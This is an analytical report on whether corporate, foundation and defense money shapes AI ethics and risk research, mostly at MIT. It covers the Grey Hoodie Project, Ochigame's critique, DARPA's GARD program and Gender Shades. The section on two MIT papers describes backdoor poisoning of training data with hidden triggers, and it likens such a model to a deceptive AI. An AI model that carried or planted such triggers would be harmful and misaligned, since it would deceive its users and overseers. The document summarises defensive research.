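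"The Grey Hoodie Project" covers 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, excluding emeritus professors. It uses their CVs and personal websites to identify awards or grants from 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. The list, chosen through discussion and a vote among people who did not write the paper, excludes companies such as Oracle, Cisco and Adobe. The study also records whether each professor published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

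Abdalla and Abdalla labelled each professor "yes", "no" or "unknown", using "unknown" when the professor's website had too little information. They treated any published CV as complete, so they labelled a professor who left out a Google grant "no".

Abdalla and Abdalla could determine the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52 percent) had received company money at some point. Among the 33 who had published an ethics paper, the figure was 19 (58 percent). Abdalla and Abdalla point out that the percentage is higher for this group, but the 52 percent includes the same 33 professors. The useful comparison is with professors who had not published an ethics paper. Abdalla and Abdalla leave it out, so the table includes it, calculated by subtraction.

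| Group | Company money | None | Unknown | Share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| With an ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |
| Without an ethics paper | 58 | 58 | 102 | 50% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| MIT, all | 22 | 14 | 30 | 61% |
| MIT, with an ethics paper | 2 | 2 | 5 | 50% |

The gap is 58 percent against 50, or about 8 points. With only 33 people in the smaller group, the 95 percent margin of error is wide:

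margin = 1.96 × √(0.576 × 0.424 / 33 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 116) ≈ 0.19

If we treat these professors as a sample of computer scientists at similar universities, the true gap could be anywhere from about 27 points in this direction to 12 points in the other. An investigator would need roughly 675 professors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

The whole 8-point gap could be due to working on AI rather than writing about ethics, a possible confounder that Abdalla and Abdalla mention. Professors who work on AI had the same 58 percent rate as those with an ethics paper, while the rate for those who don't work on AI comes to 44 percent (29 of 66). Companies have commercial reasons to fund AI research, and people who write about AI ethics in a computer science department often work on AI.

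The study's evidence on MIT is even more limited. Only four MIT professors with an ethics paper had known funding, and two of them had company money. Among MIT professors with known funding and no ethics paper, 20 of 32 had company money. The gap at MIT therefore goes the other way, but it means nothing with only four people in one group. Funding was unknown for 30 of MIT's 66 computer science professors, so the share with company money could be as low as 33 percent or as high as 79 percent.

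The IBM lab provides a rough check on the count. Abdalla and Abdalla found three MIT professors with IBM money, while at about the same time more than 100 MIT investigators had projects in a lab IBM funded. Both numbers can be right, since the study covered one department and the investigators came from across the university, but it is hard to believe that only three of those investigators were computer science professors. More likely, professors don't list a project in a university lab as an award from IBM, in which case some of the study's "no" answers should be "yes".

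### The 84 percent figure

In the study, 84 percent of professors (125 of the 148 with enough information) had some financial tie to the 14 companies. Among professors with an ethics paper, 32 of 33 did. These ties include past jobs, internships and consulting, as well as company funding for a PhD or postdoctoral position. A professor who spent one summer at Microsoft 15 years ago therefore counts the same as one whose lab depends on Google funding.

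Abdalla and Abdalla's handling of missing information probably pushes these percentages up further. One known tie is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires knowing about a professor's grants, student funding and past jobs. Of the nine MIT professors with an ethics paper, two were "yes", two "no" and five "unknown" when the question was only about grants. When it covered any tie, two were "yes", none "no" and seven "unknown". The two who had no company grants were apparently excluded from the calculation because their other ties were unknown, so the share at MIT rose from 50 to 100 percent without anyone finding another tie.

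The study also contains copying errors. In the table of wider ties among AI researchers, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the rows for ethics authors, so the four universities add up to 61 people with ties instead of the stated 75. MIT's row and the total are consistent with the rest of the study, so the error doesn't affect the main results. In the list of funders, the sums of the universities' figures for Microsoft and IBM each differ from the stated total by one.

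Other writers have overstated the study's results. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* says 84 percent of computer science professors "receive at least some industry funding". This appears to be the study's figure, but the article omits that it also counts past jobs and student funding. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, write that a "large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments had taken such money. The study found that 58 percent of the ethics faculty with known funding had done so, or 39 percent of all ethics faculty, and one of its four universities is Canadian. VentureBeat reported "nearly 60%" for all faculty in December 2020, though it was covering an earlier version of the paper.

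About half of these professors had received company money at some time in their careers, while only about a tenth of the papers that Gnewuch and Ruas examined named an industry funder. The figure for papers is more useful here because each paper has its own framing.

### Whether these ties affect the research

Abdalla and Abdalla did not measure framing, so a professor who used a Google grant to write a paper attacking Google would count the same as one who praised it. They argue that money matters by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry, which set up a council to fund independent research on smoking and health. The council's lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and the council gave most of its money to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Scientists could see what would get funded and choose their questions accordingly. Abdalla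 and Abdalla say that they cannot prove technology companies intend anything similar, because no lawsuit has forced those companies to release their files.

They also counted ties at a conference and in two journals. FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, took money from at least one of the 14 companies in each of the three years they checked. In *Nature* and *Science*, 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society had at least one author with a past or present tie. These figures have the same weakness as the count of professors, since nobody compared what authors with ties wrote to what authors without them wrote.

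Young and colleagues cite reviews of clinical trials that found company sponsorship was associated with results favorable to the sponsor, even where the trials were rigorous. A company can get this outcome by publishing selectively, without anyone faking data. This is a good reason to take the worry about corporate funding seriously, but a drug trial's result is either good or bad for the sponsor, and it is much less obvious which framing of AI risk is good for IBM.

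Companies can also benefit from research they did not influence. Young and colleagues describe how Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited work from an MIT lab and the organization Cortico to Congress as independent evidence while Twitter was collaborating closely with both. Dorsey could have cited the work even if Twitter had not affected what the MIT researchers wrote.

The best reply to these worries comes from the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who commented under the Princeton post that it presented no evidence that companies control the research agenda. He argued that universities, companies and governments all want machine learning that is more robust, explainable and secure, and that there is nothing to control when everyone agrees on what matters. He also suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the companies' agenda.

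If Dietterich is right, trustworthy-AI language is a poor sign of company influence, because researchers would use it whoever funded them. His argument seems convincing for most of the IBM lab's work. But he makes an exception for questions about who gains and loses power from AI. He thinks universities must act as a counterweight to industry on those questions, and that those who take company money must be especially careful.

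The computer scientist Rediet Abebe, who said in 2020 that she would refuse Google's money, was less confident that care is enough. VentureBeat quotes her as saying that one person might keep funding separate from research, but that if many people take money from the same source, "there's going to be a communal shift". Her claim is about the group, so a single professor who criticizes a sponsor does not refute it. Testing it would require comparing the topics that whole departments study over time.

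### Ochigame's account of "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, made the most detailed accusation of corporate influence on AI research there. Ochigame had spent 14 months in the AI ethics group led by Joichi Ito, the director of the Media Lab, and left in August 2019 after Ito admitted taking money from Jeffrey Epstein. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI", which Ito had done much to promote, served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions.

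Governments could respond to a technology such as facial recognition by leaving companies to follow voluntary principles, requiring technical fixes that hardly affect profits, or severely restricting the technology. Ochigame thought that companies could accept the first two options, and that research on "bias" and "fairness" helped them by suggesting that a repaired system would be acceptable. Microsoft, for example, lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring measures such as tests for bias, while San Francisco and several other cities were banning facial recognition.

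The three-way score would miss this kind of influence. A paper that says facial recognition misidentifies Black people more often gets a point for near-term harm, whether it calls for better training data or a ban. If Ochigame is right, company money changes the remedy a paper proposes but not the danger it describes. A study of company-funded papers should therefore also record the remedy.

Ochigame's main example is a dispute over bail. The Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In November 2018 the partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use these algorithms. The partnership's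 draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Four of the Media Lab researchers objected and urged Ito to withdraw the lab from the partnership, but the lab stayed.

The account quotes emails from the partnership's staff, three of Ochigame's colleagues and Ito. In the strongest, Ito told David Siegel, a hedge fund manager on MIT's governing board, that the partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" about such algorithms. Ochigame also describes a meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the partnership, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said their intentions had been better. An email Ito sent before the meeting partly supports this. Neither man responded to requests for comment.

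These emails are good evidence that the partnership took a milder position than the MIT researchers wanted, but poor evidence that it changed what those researchers thought or wrote. The researchers reached a conclusion that the partnership did not share and told their director, who largely agreed. The companies gained MIT's name on the membership list. The partnership also compromised by adding to its final statement that many experts think nobody should be jailed on a score alone. Ochigame considered this an easy concession, since none of the big companies in the partnership sold bail software. But that also means they had little money at stake in this example.

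Ochigame's broadest claim is that most well-funded work on ethical AI matched the industry's agenda. The article gives examples but no count, so this claim is much less well supported than the story about bail.

Later writers have sometimes treated Ochigame's article as if it were several sources. Abdalla and Abdalla write that members of the partnership came to realize that no nonprofit had any power in it. They took this from the article, which quotes it from one colleague's email. VentureBeat quoted the same line, so all three publications rely on a single email for this claim.

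### Who paid for the ethics research

Ito's AI ethics work is hard to classify by funder because most of the money came from technology investors rather than companies. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) lists the donors to a joint fund run by the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board, gave $10 million, as did Luminate, an organization founded by the investment group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million.

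All $26 million would probably count as philanthropy by the funders' legal form, but 77 percent of it came from fortunes made in technology. Ochigame described the money as philanthropic when urging Ito to leave the partnership, writing that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors should be enough for the lab to take a bold position. The Intercept discloses that Omidyar funds it too, so the same fortune helped pay for both the ethics program and the article by the program's best-known critic.

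The fund also supported groups that wanted the legal restrictions Ochigame says companies were trying to avoid. Its grantees included the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed the misuse of face surveillance, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which studied the algorithms used in bail decisions. Etulain and colleagues link the fund's grants to a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. A fund that existed only to protect companies from regulation would be unlikely to make such grants.

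This evidence is easier to reconcile with Ochigame's claim about where most of the money went, since advocacy groups received 5 percent of it and academic institutions 80 percent. The fund's managers and donors also commissioned the evaluation, which relies heavily on grantees' accounts of their own achievements. Still, a ban is a matter of public record, and the grant to the ACLU shows that the fund's donors were at least willing to pay for a campaign against a product that large technology companies sold.

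### The argument over what "AI ethics" means

Some of those who responded to Ochigame disagreed about who counts as working on AI ethics. Green describes critics who thought the article oversimplified by ignoring the many scholars and activists who use ethics to expose and resist harm. Some scholars who study such harms agreed with Ochigame. Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, called the article "All the way correct", and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin wrote that "many of us do not frame our work as 'ethical AI'".

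Both sides could be right about the people they had in mind. Ochigame's charge is too broad if "AI ethics" means everyone who studies harm from AI. It is more plausible, but covers fewer researchers, if the term means only people who use that label, often with company support. This is another reason to classify MIT papers by the danger they describe rather than by the label, since some of the strongest critics of these harms avoid the word "ethics".

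In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) also argued that companies were using "ethics" to defend regulating themselves, but she used "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether in response. Her draft is dated about three weeks before Ochigame's article, so it was not a reply.

When VentureBeat asked the partnership's director, Terah Lyons, about such criticism, she gave a more practical answer, saying that changing large companies takes time. The digital rights group Access Now had waited before resigning in 2020, saying that it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes.

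The history of the subject also counts against the idea that companies invented it after 2016. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection that reprints Ochigame's essay, traces technical research on fairness to earlier work, including a 2013 paper on racial discrimination in online advertising by Latanya Sweeney, who was at Harvard. Phan and colleagues criticize company funding, but they admit that they too noticed how easy it was to get grants for work on AI ethics. Their own project had a grant from an Australian academy.

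Ochigame acknowledges the earlier research and dates the start of the field to a 2012 paper by Microsoft computer scientists. In a 2017 interview, the paper's lead author, Cynthia Dwork, told Ochigame that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. She said Microsoft's managers encouraged her to work on it because the company was building a new advertising system and wanted one "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft declined to comment. If Dwork remembered correctly, the concern was hers and the company had its own reason to support the work. Her managers might have been less encouraging if she had proposed a paper arguing that targeted advertising should be illegal.

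## MIT groups with defense and civilian federal funding

Defense agencies give researchers a more detailed description of the danger to work on than IBM or Open Philanthropy does. DARPA publishes a call that names the problem, funds people who propose to solve it, and checks their progress against targets. MIT papers with DARPA funding describe the danger DARPA named, but MIT researchers were already describing it the same way before the call, as were people with civilian funding.

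### How a defense program sets its terms

In February 2019 DARPA asked for proposals for a four-year program on attacks against machine learning. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) defines the problem as deception, meaning the manipulation of what a system takes in to make it behave incorrectly. Putting stickers on a street sign would count, as would tampering with training data. DARPA ruled out work on privacy, ordinary noise and general cybersecurity. A researcher studying whether hiring software treats women unfairly would have had little reason to apply.

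DARPA also defined success in numbers. Let N be a system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. The two main measures are:

success rate = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 percent to 10, an existing defense raises it to 30, and a new one raises it to 50. The new defense has a success rate of 40/80 = 0.5 and an improvement of 40/20 = 2. For images, DARPA wanted a success rate and improvement above 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the last. This defense would pass the first phase and fail the second.

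For sound and video, the final target for improvement was 100. A defense can hardly make a system more accurate than it was before the attack, so a score of 100 is possible only if the existing defense recovers less than about 1 percent of the lost accuracy. DARPA therefore seems to have thought the existing defenses were close to useless.

Researchers in the program had to attend two reviews a year, speak to the program manager monthly and send quarterly technical reports. Their papers counted as deliverables. DARPA could also start with a small award and add money later. According to HigherGov, a database of government awards, the University of Maryland's GARD award began at $186,000 with a base period of 12 months and grew to $3,077,884 over more than four years. A professor whose next year of funding depends on a review has more reason to stay on the sponsor's topic than one with a four-year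 gift.

Some of the call's vocabulary reappeared in the awards. DARPA had named the central part of the program "Principled Defenses", and the Maryland team called its project "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks: A Principled Way Forward", according to the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. This may be a coincidence, since "principled" is a common word in computer science, but we would expect applicants to echo a sponsor's language in their proposals.

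Ideas also went from MIT to DARPA. DARPA's call cites "the Madry defense", which came out of Aleksander Madry's robustness research at MIT, as an example of an existing defense that researchers would have to beat. The agreement between Madry's papers and the call therefore came at least partly from Madry's influence on DARPA, though someone who compared only texts from 2019 onward could mistake it for DARPA's influence on Madry.

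### Two MIT papers on one problem

At least three papers with MIT authors acknowledge funding from DARPA contract HR001120C0015. The contract was probably part of GARD, although none of the papers mentions the program. All three are on GARD's subject, and the earliest, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, appeared in February 2020, about two months after the program's planned start. MIT's list of federal awards also includes a DARPA project with nearly the same name as the program, "Guaranteed Robust Artificial Intelligence".

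The other two papers are useful to compare because both study backdoor attacks but have different sets of funders. In these attacks, someone plants altered examples in the training data so that the finished model works normally until a trigger, such as a small red square, appears in its input. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) acknowledges support only from DARPA. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc, Madry and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges support from the same DARPA contract, as well as from the NSF and Open Philanthropy.

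Jin and colleagues observe that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve a model's performance on clean ones, and vice versa. They therefore sort the data into groups where training on one group improves performance only on that group, then throw out the poisoned groups. This cut the attacker's success rate to below 1 percent in 134 of 165 tests. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger can look just like an ordinary feature of the data. After they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, adding a hat to another kind of picture pushed the model toward answering "cat". Their method assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model, and removes the examples that seem to contain it.

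Both abstracts would be rated 100 percent trustworthy AI on the three-way score. In both, the danger is an attacker who manipulates a model, and neither abstract contains the word "safety", though DARPA and Open Philanthropy had each used it to describe robustness research. Open Philanthropy's money doesn't seem to have changed the framing. A model that behaves well until it sees a signal resembles the deceptive AI that people worried about loss of control describe, so Khaddaj and colleagues could easily have opened with that comparison. They wrote instead that backdoor attacks "pose a serious threat to machine learning systems".

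One difference between the papers is that Jin and colleagues, who had only DARPA money, give the example of a sticker that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This example is used across the field, so it doesn't show DARPA's influence. DARPA (2019) had announced GARD with a similar story, in which a self-driving car would speed through an altered stop sign, but Jin and colleagues credit their example to research that first appeared in 2017, and one of their two datasets consists of traffic signs. The summary of a civilian NSF award on GrantEngine, a site that compiles grants, also uses a sticker on a stop sign.

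DARPA helped fund both papers, so comparing them can't show what effect its money had. Madry's earlier 2017 paper, which had no DARPA funding, already had a trustworthy-AI framing, and he and his students published on backdoors in 2018, the year before the call. Madry's group therefore already had both the topic and the framing by then. DARPA's money may still have led MIT to do more of this research, and a handful of papers can't rule out subtler changes.

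### The Air Force accelerator and Lincoln Laboratory

The Air Force accelerator gave MIT more say over its research topics. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (2021), the Air Force and MIT chose the first ten projects together, whereas the department normally advertises the topics it will fund. Air Force personnel also work on the research teams, much as IBM employees do in IBM's lab. In May 2024 the program, formally the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, announced a five-year extension.

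Prothmann, Reid and colleagues (2025) write in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* that the program aims to "expand the competitive advantage of the United States". This purpose doesn't fit any of the three framings. It implies that the danger is another country getting ahead. A coder should record that separately, because coding it as trustworthy AI would make defense funding look like a better predictor of that framing than it is.

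The research page of the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator describes 15 projects, and only about a third of the descriptions mention a way an AI system could fail or mislead someone.

| MIT project leader | Subject | Danger named |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Glass | Language models | Models invent facts, leak sensitive information or give way to attacks |
| Julie Shah | Teams of people and machines | People rely on a system more or less than its performance justifies |
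| Bill Freeman | Satellite and aerial images | Models represent a real scene inaccurately |
| Gregory Wornell | Radio signals | Adversaries or interference disrupt the system |

All four fit the trustworthy-AI framing. Most of the other projects, on subjects such as weather forecasting and aircraft design, would come closer to "no danger stated". Daniela Rus's team wants to use AI as protection, in a system that warns a human operator about hazards. None of the 15 descriptions mentions extinction, humanity losing control of AI, or discrimination.

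Even within this framing, the military context can change what researchers worry about. Glass's team describes the failings of language models as "fatal weaknesses" that limit their use by the military. The team is therefore concerned both that the models can do harm and that these failings limit the sponsor's use of them.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the accelerator for the Air Force, has argued that too little trust in automation can kill people. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least 17 F-16 pilots died in collisions during the 14 years the military waited to require an automatic system that could have prevented them. The technology worked, Hamilton said, but "people didn't trust it". A researcher studying medical AI might share his concern with trust but conclude that doctors should rely on the software less. Both would get the same framing label despite their opposite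 recommendations.

A keyword search would misclassify at least one of these projects. The title of Shah's project includes "Transparent Value Alignment", and people who worry about loss of control often use the word "alignment". But the project's description is about helping people and machines on the same team predict each other's actions.

Lincoln Laboratory's framing is harder to isolate. Its staff help lead 14 of the 15 accelerator projects, all except Shah's, so, as with papers from the IBM lab, a campus researcher may not have written the introduction. Lincoln also does classified work, so its published papers may not reflect how its researchers usually describe risk. Support from this defense laboratory can extend to papers with other funders. For their Open Philanthropy-funded paper on backdoors, Khaddaj and colleagues ran some experiments on the MIT SuperCloud, a computing cluster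 that Lincoln operates.

Neil Thompson, whose FutureTech group got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, also works on an accelerator project led by Charles Leiserson. The project aims to help people build fast AI applications more quickly, and its description cites the end of Moore's law as one difficulty. MIT had also said that Thompson's Open Philanthropy project grew out of work on the end of Moore's law. The research had much the same starting point for both sponsors, although one wanted faster AI and the other was worried about where AI was heading.

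### Defense money behind other framings

Defense agencies sometimes fund work outside the trustworthy-AI framing. The Navy project at MIT on fairness in online platforms sounds like research on near-term harm. DARPA supported some of Kevin Esvelt's work on controlling gene editing while he was warning about engineered pandemics, which shows that a defense agency will fund someone who writes about catastrophe, though that work was on biology, not AI.

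Even GARD funded research with some connection to fairness. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), apparently from outside MIT, acknowledges the program's support and cites a paper on making predictions fairer. The paper is worth following up, but it does not count as a counterexample because a citation alone doesn't show how it frames AI risk.

Defense sponsors also change their own vocabulary. In 2019 DARPA excluded attacks on military systems from GARD, and in DARPA (2021) the agency again gave civilian examples, such as an attack on a content recommendation system. MIT researchers could therefore write about ordinary cars and still match their sponsor's framing. DARPA's next big call on the subject was titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, and its synopsis (MySetAside, 2025) begins with the military's wish to use AI and the advantage it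 may give in battle. If MIT researchers funded by such a call kept writing about stop signs, that would be good evidence that they choose their framing for other researchers and not for the sponsor.

### The National Science Foundation

The NSF is a useful comparison because it funds similar computer science without a military customer. If trustworthy-AI language came from defense money, NSF-funded work should use less of it, but the NSF-funded examples here use it too. One is the award with the stop sign. Another is *Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomy*, an NSF award that OpenGrants lists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that could be at MIT or Harvard. According to its summary, "rare mistakes can cause injuries or cascading disruptions". Few people could tell that summary from a defense-funded one without seeing the agency's name.

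The NSF used mostly trustworthy-AI language to describe a program that drew on money from a donor concerned about AI catastrophe. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the program and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The NSF justified the program by saying that AI systems were growing, gaining new capabilities and entering "high-stakes settings". It asked for systems that withstand extreme events and for ways to spot unsafe behavior. The mention of new capabilities may reflect the donor's concerns.

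The NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov reports went to 11 projects. Researchers on one of the partnership's awards, which GrantEngine also lists, will test their methods on small self-driving race cars. Open Philanthropy, which is chiefly concerned with global catastrophe, helped pay for this research and may well think that such work helps with more dangerous systems later. But a coder who saw only the award's summary would have little reason to suspect that Open Philanthropy helped fund it.

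An MIT award from this program would be especially informative because one grant would combine a civilian agency's review with money from a donor concerned about catastrophe. Investigators can search for one in the NSF's award database, since summaries of the partnership's awards, including the one described above, should name Open Philanthropy. They should classify the funder as "mixed" and compare the resulting papers with the same professor's papers from ordinary NSF grants.

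### The federal changes of 2025

In 2025 the federal government changed which kinds of AI research it wanted, for reasons unrelated to any MIT professor. The change may therefore be a natural experiment, an outside event that changes funding for some researchers and not others. Studying such an event avoids the usual problem that sponsors and researchers choose each other.

The changes at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are the best documented. In February, Fortune (2025) reported that planned staff cuts threatened NIST's AI Safety Institute. In March, NIST sent new instructions to the institute's outside partners. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired article, the agency removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also dropped work on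 labeling synthetic content and asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium in 2026.

NIST's instructions were for partners, not grantees, so they put less financial pressure on researchers than losing a grant would. The NSF applied stronger pressure that April when it decided to end awards that no longer matched its priorities, including some on misinformation. The overall fall in federally funded research on campus is a poor measure of how much this affected MIT's research on AI harms, because it covers every subject and combines canceled awards with grants that ran out. An investigator would need a list of the MIT awards that agencies ended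 early, with the summary of each.

An older copy of the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator research page refers to "Department of Defense stakeholders", and the current one says "Department of War". MIT updated the sponsor's name, and the change is not evidence of how anyone there sees the risks of AI.

An investigator could measure a change in framing by comparing two groups of researchers who wrote about near-term harm before 2025, one that relied on the affected agencies and one that did not. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second. Suppose the share of abstracts about near-term harm falls from 40 to 28 percent in the first group and from 38 to 34 percent in the second. The effect is (28 − 40) − (34 − 38) = −8 percentage points. Subtracting the second group's 4-point fall is meant to remove changes that would have happened anyway, such as a shift of interest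 toward new kinds of AI.

Some researchers in the second group, who have foundation money, might also drop the word "fairness" in the hope of winning a federal grant next year, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Researchers outside the United States would be a useful third group. The investigator should also count people who stopped publishing, because losing a grant can remove papers from the sample without changing how anyone writes.

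NIST removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness", so if researchers followed the government's vocabulary, both existential-risk and near-term-harm language should have declined. Words such as "robust" and "reliable" would be the safe choice. A medical researcher could keep measuring whether software misses disease more often in Black patients but call the problem "uneven reliability". A keyword count would show a new framing, but a coder who looked for the danger described would see that only the vocabulary had changed. Grant summaries would probably change before papers, since the agency reads them first and papers can take a year or more to appear.

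MIT alone probably produces too few abstracts for this test. With the percentages above, an investigator would need about 1,100 abstracts from each group in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 8-point effect. Following the same researchers over time would reduce that number, and adding other universities that lost grants in the same months would provide more abstracts.

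## MIT researchers who study near-term harms, and who pays them

An investigator who starts with a list of donors and reads the papers they fund will miss any paper whose funder isn't on the list. The investigator can avoid this by collecting every MIT paper with a given framing, including papers that list no funder, and then looking up who paid for each one.

Suppose again that 20% of MIT papers on AI risk present extinction as the danger, and that 70% of the papers funded by donors worried about catastrophe do. If those donors fund 10 of every 100 papers, they fund 7 of the 20 extinction papers. The other 13 have different funders or none. Someone who read only the papers these donors funded would see that most are about extinction, but wouldn't learn that the donors fund only a minority of all extinction papers.

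The strength of the link is the same in both directions:

P(framing | funder) / P(framing) = P(funder | framing) / P(funder)

Here 0.70 / 0.20 and 0.35 / 0.10 both equal 3.5. Working backward still requires knowing the funder's share of all the papers. If the National Institutes of Health paid for 60 percent of MIT's papers on unfair medical software and also 60 percent of its papers on medical AI in general, the first figure would be little evidence of a link between NIH funding and research on unfairness.

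MIT researchers who study near-term harms hardly appear in the databases of donors who fund work on catastrophic AI risk. One of their studies embarrassed a sponsor of the laboratory that produced it.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research.

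Lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6 percent of one existing test set and 86.2 percent of another, so software could do well on both while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. The portraits had steady lighting and little variation in pose, which made the task easier than with ordinary snapshots.

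The table shows the three companies' results, with overall accuracy from AI News (2019), and which companies the Media Lab listed as members in its reports for 2017 and 2019.

| Company | Overall accuracy | Errors on darker-skinned women | Media Lab member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | No |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | No |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | Yes |

No company's software got more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men wrong.

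IBM's overall accuracy doesn't show how uneven its errors were. Its software made about 154 mistakes on 1,270 faces, an error rate of 12.1 percent. About 94 of those mistakes were on the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in the set, an error rate of 34.7 percent. About a fifth of the faces therefore accounted for three-fifths of the errors.

One weakness of the design is that skin type nearly coincides with continent. Of the African members of parliament, 86.2 percent had darker skin, compared with 3.1 percent of the Europeans, so a difference between the parliaments' photographers could be mistaken for a difference between skin types. South Africa had enough members with lighter skin and enough with darker skin for a separate check, and the pattern there was similar.

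The abstract scores entirely as near-term harm on the three-way score. It opens by discussing algorithms that discriminate by race and gender, reports that the software misclassified darker-skinned women most often, and calls for "genuinely fair, transparent and accountable" systems. A coder could count the sentence about misclassification as trustworthy AI, since it describes a system that fails, but the abstract's overall label would still be near-term harm. The introduction makes the concern plainer with the example of someone wrongly accused of a crime because software misidentified them in security footage.

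### The sponsor with the lowest score

IBM joined the Media Lab while the study was under way. MIT Media Lab's *MIT Reports to the President 2016–2017* lists it among 20 new members in the year to June 2017, and Buolamwini and Gebru were examining the older test sets that April and May. The 2018–2019 report still lists IBM as a member, so it was almost certainly one when the paper came out in February 2018. In September 2017, MIT announced that IBM had also agreed to fund its own AI lab at MIT.

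Five months after IBM made one of its largest commitments to MIT, a student in an IBM-sponsored laboratory published a study in which IBM's software did worst. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim about corporate money, that MIT researchers won't publish results that make a sponsor look bad.

The case is less informative about sponsors with more control. The Media Lab listed more than 80 members, which supplied $30 million of its budget of about $73 million that year. The average was roughly $350,000 each, or half a percent of the budget. If IBM paid about that much, the lab could have lost the money without much trouble. MIT Media Lab's *Levels of Sponsorship* lists benefits that include access to all the lab's research, visits, events and free use of its inventions. These give a company less influence over a particular project than IBM has in its own lab.

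We can't tell from one published study how many students decided against testing a member's product. Google was a member in both years and sold face-analysis software. It was not among the companies tested, but it offered no public gender classifier to test at the time.

Microsoft was not a member, but it employed Gebru. A coder who sorted papers by their authors' employers would count *Gender Shades* as partly Microsoft's, though it also criticized Microsoft's software.

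According to Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI*, the leaders of IBM's project replied within a day of receiving the results, and the company cut its error rate for dark-skinned women to about 4 percent. A follow-up audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini put the rate at about 17 percent, still an improvement but a smaller one. The audit also found similar disparities in Amazon's software, as Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* notes. The MIT Media Lab featured the audit in its report for 2019, along with Buolamwini's testimony to Congress on facial recognition and civil rights, even though the work had embarrassed one of the lab's members.

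In June 2020 IBM gave up facial recognition altogether. The decision came during protests against racism and police violence, but *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020) traces it partly to *Gender Shades*. Rodrigo Ochigame charges that companies like research on bias because it implies that the problem can be fixed. That fits IBM's first response much better than its decision to give up the technology.

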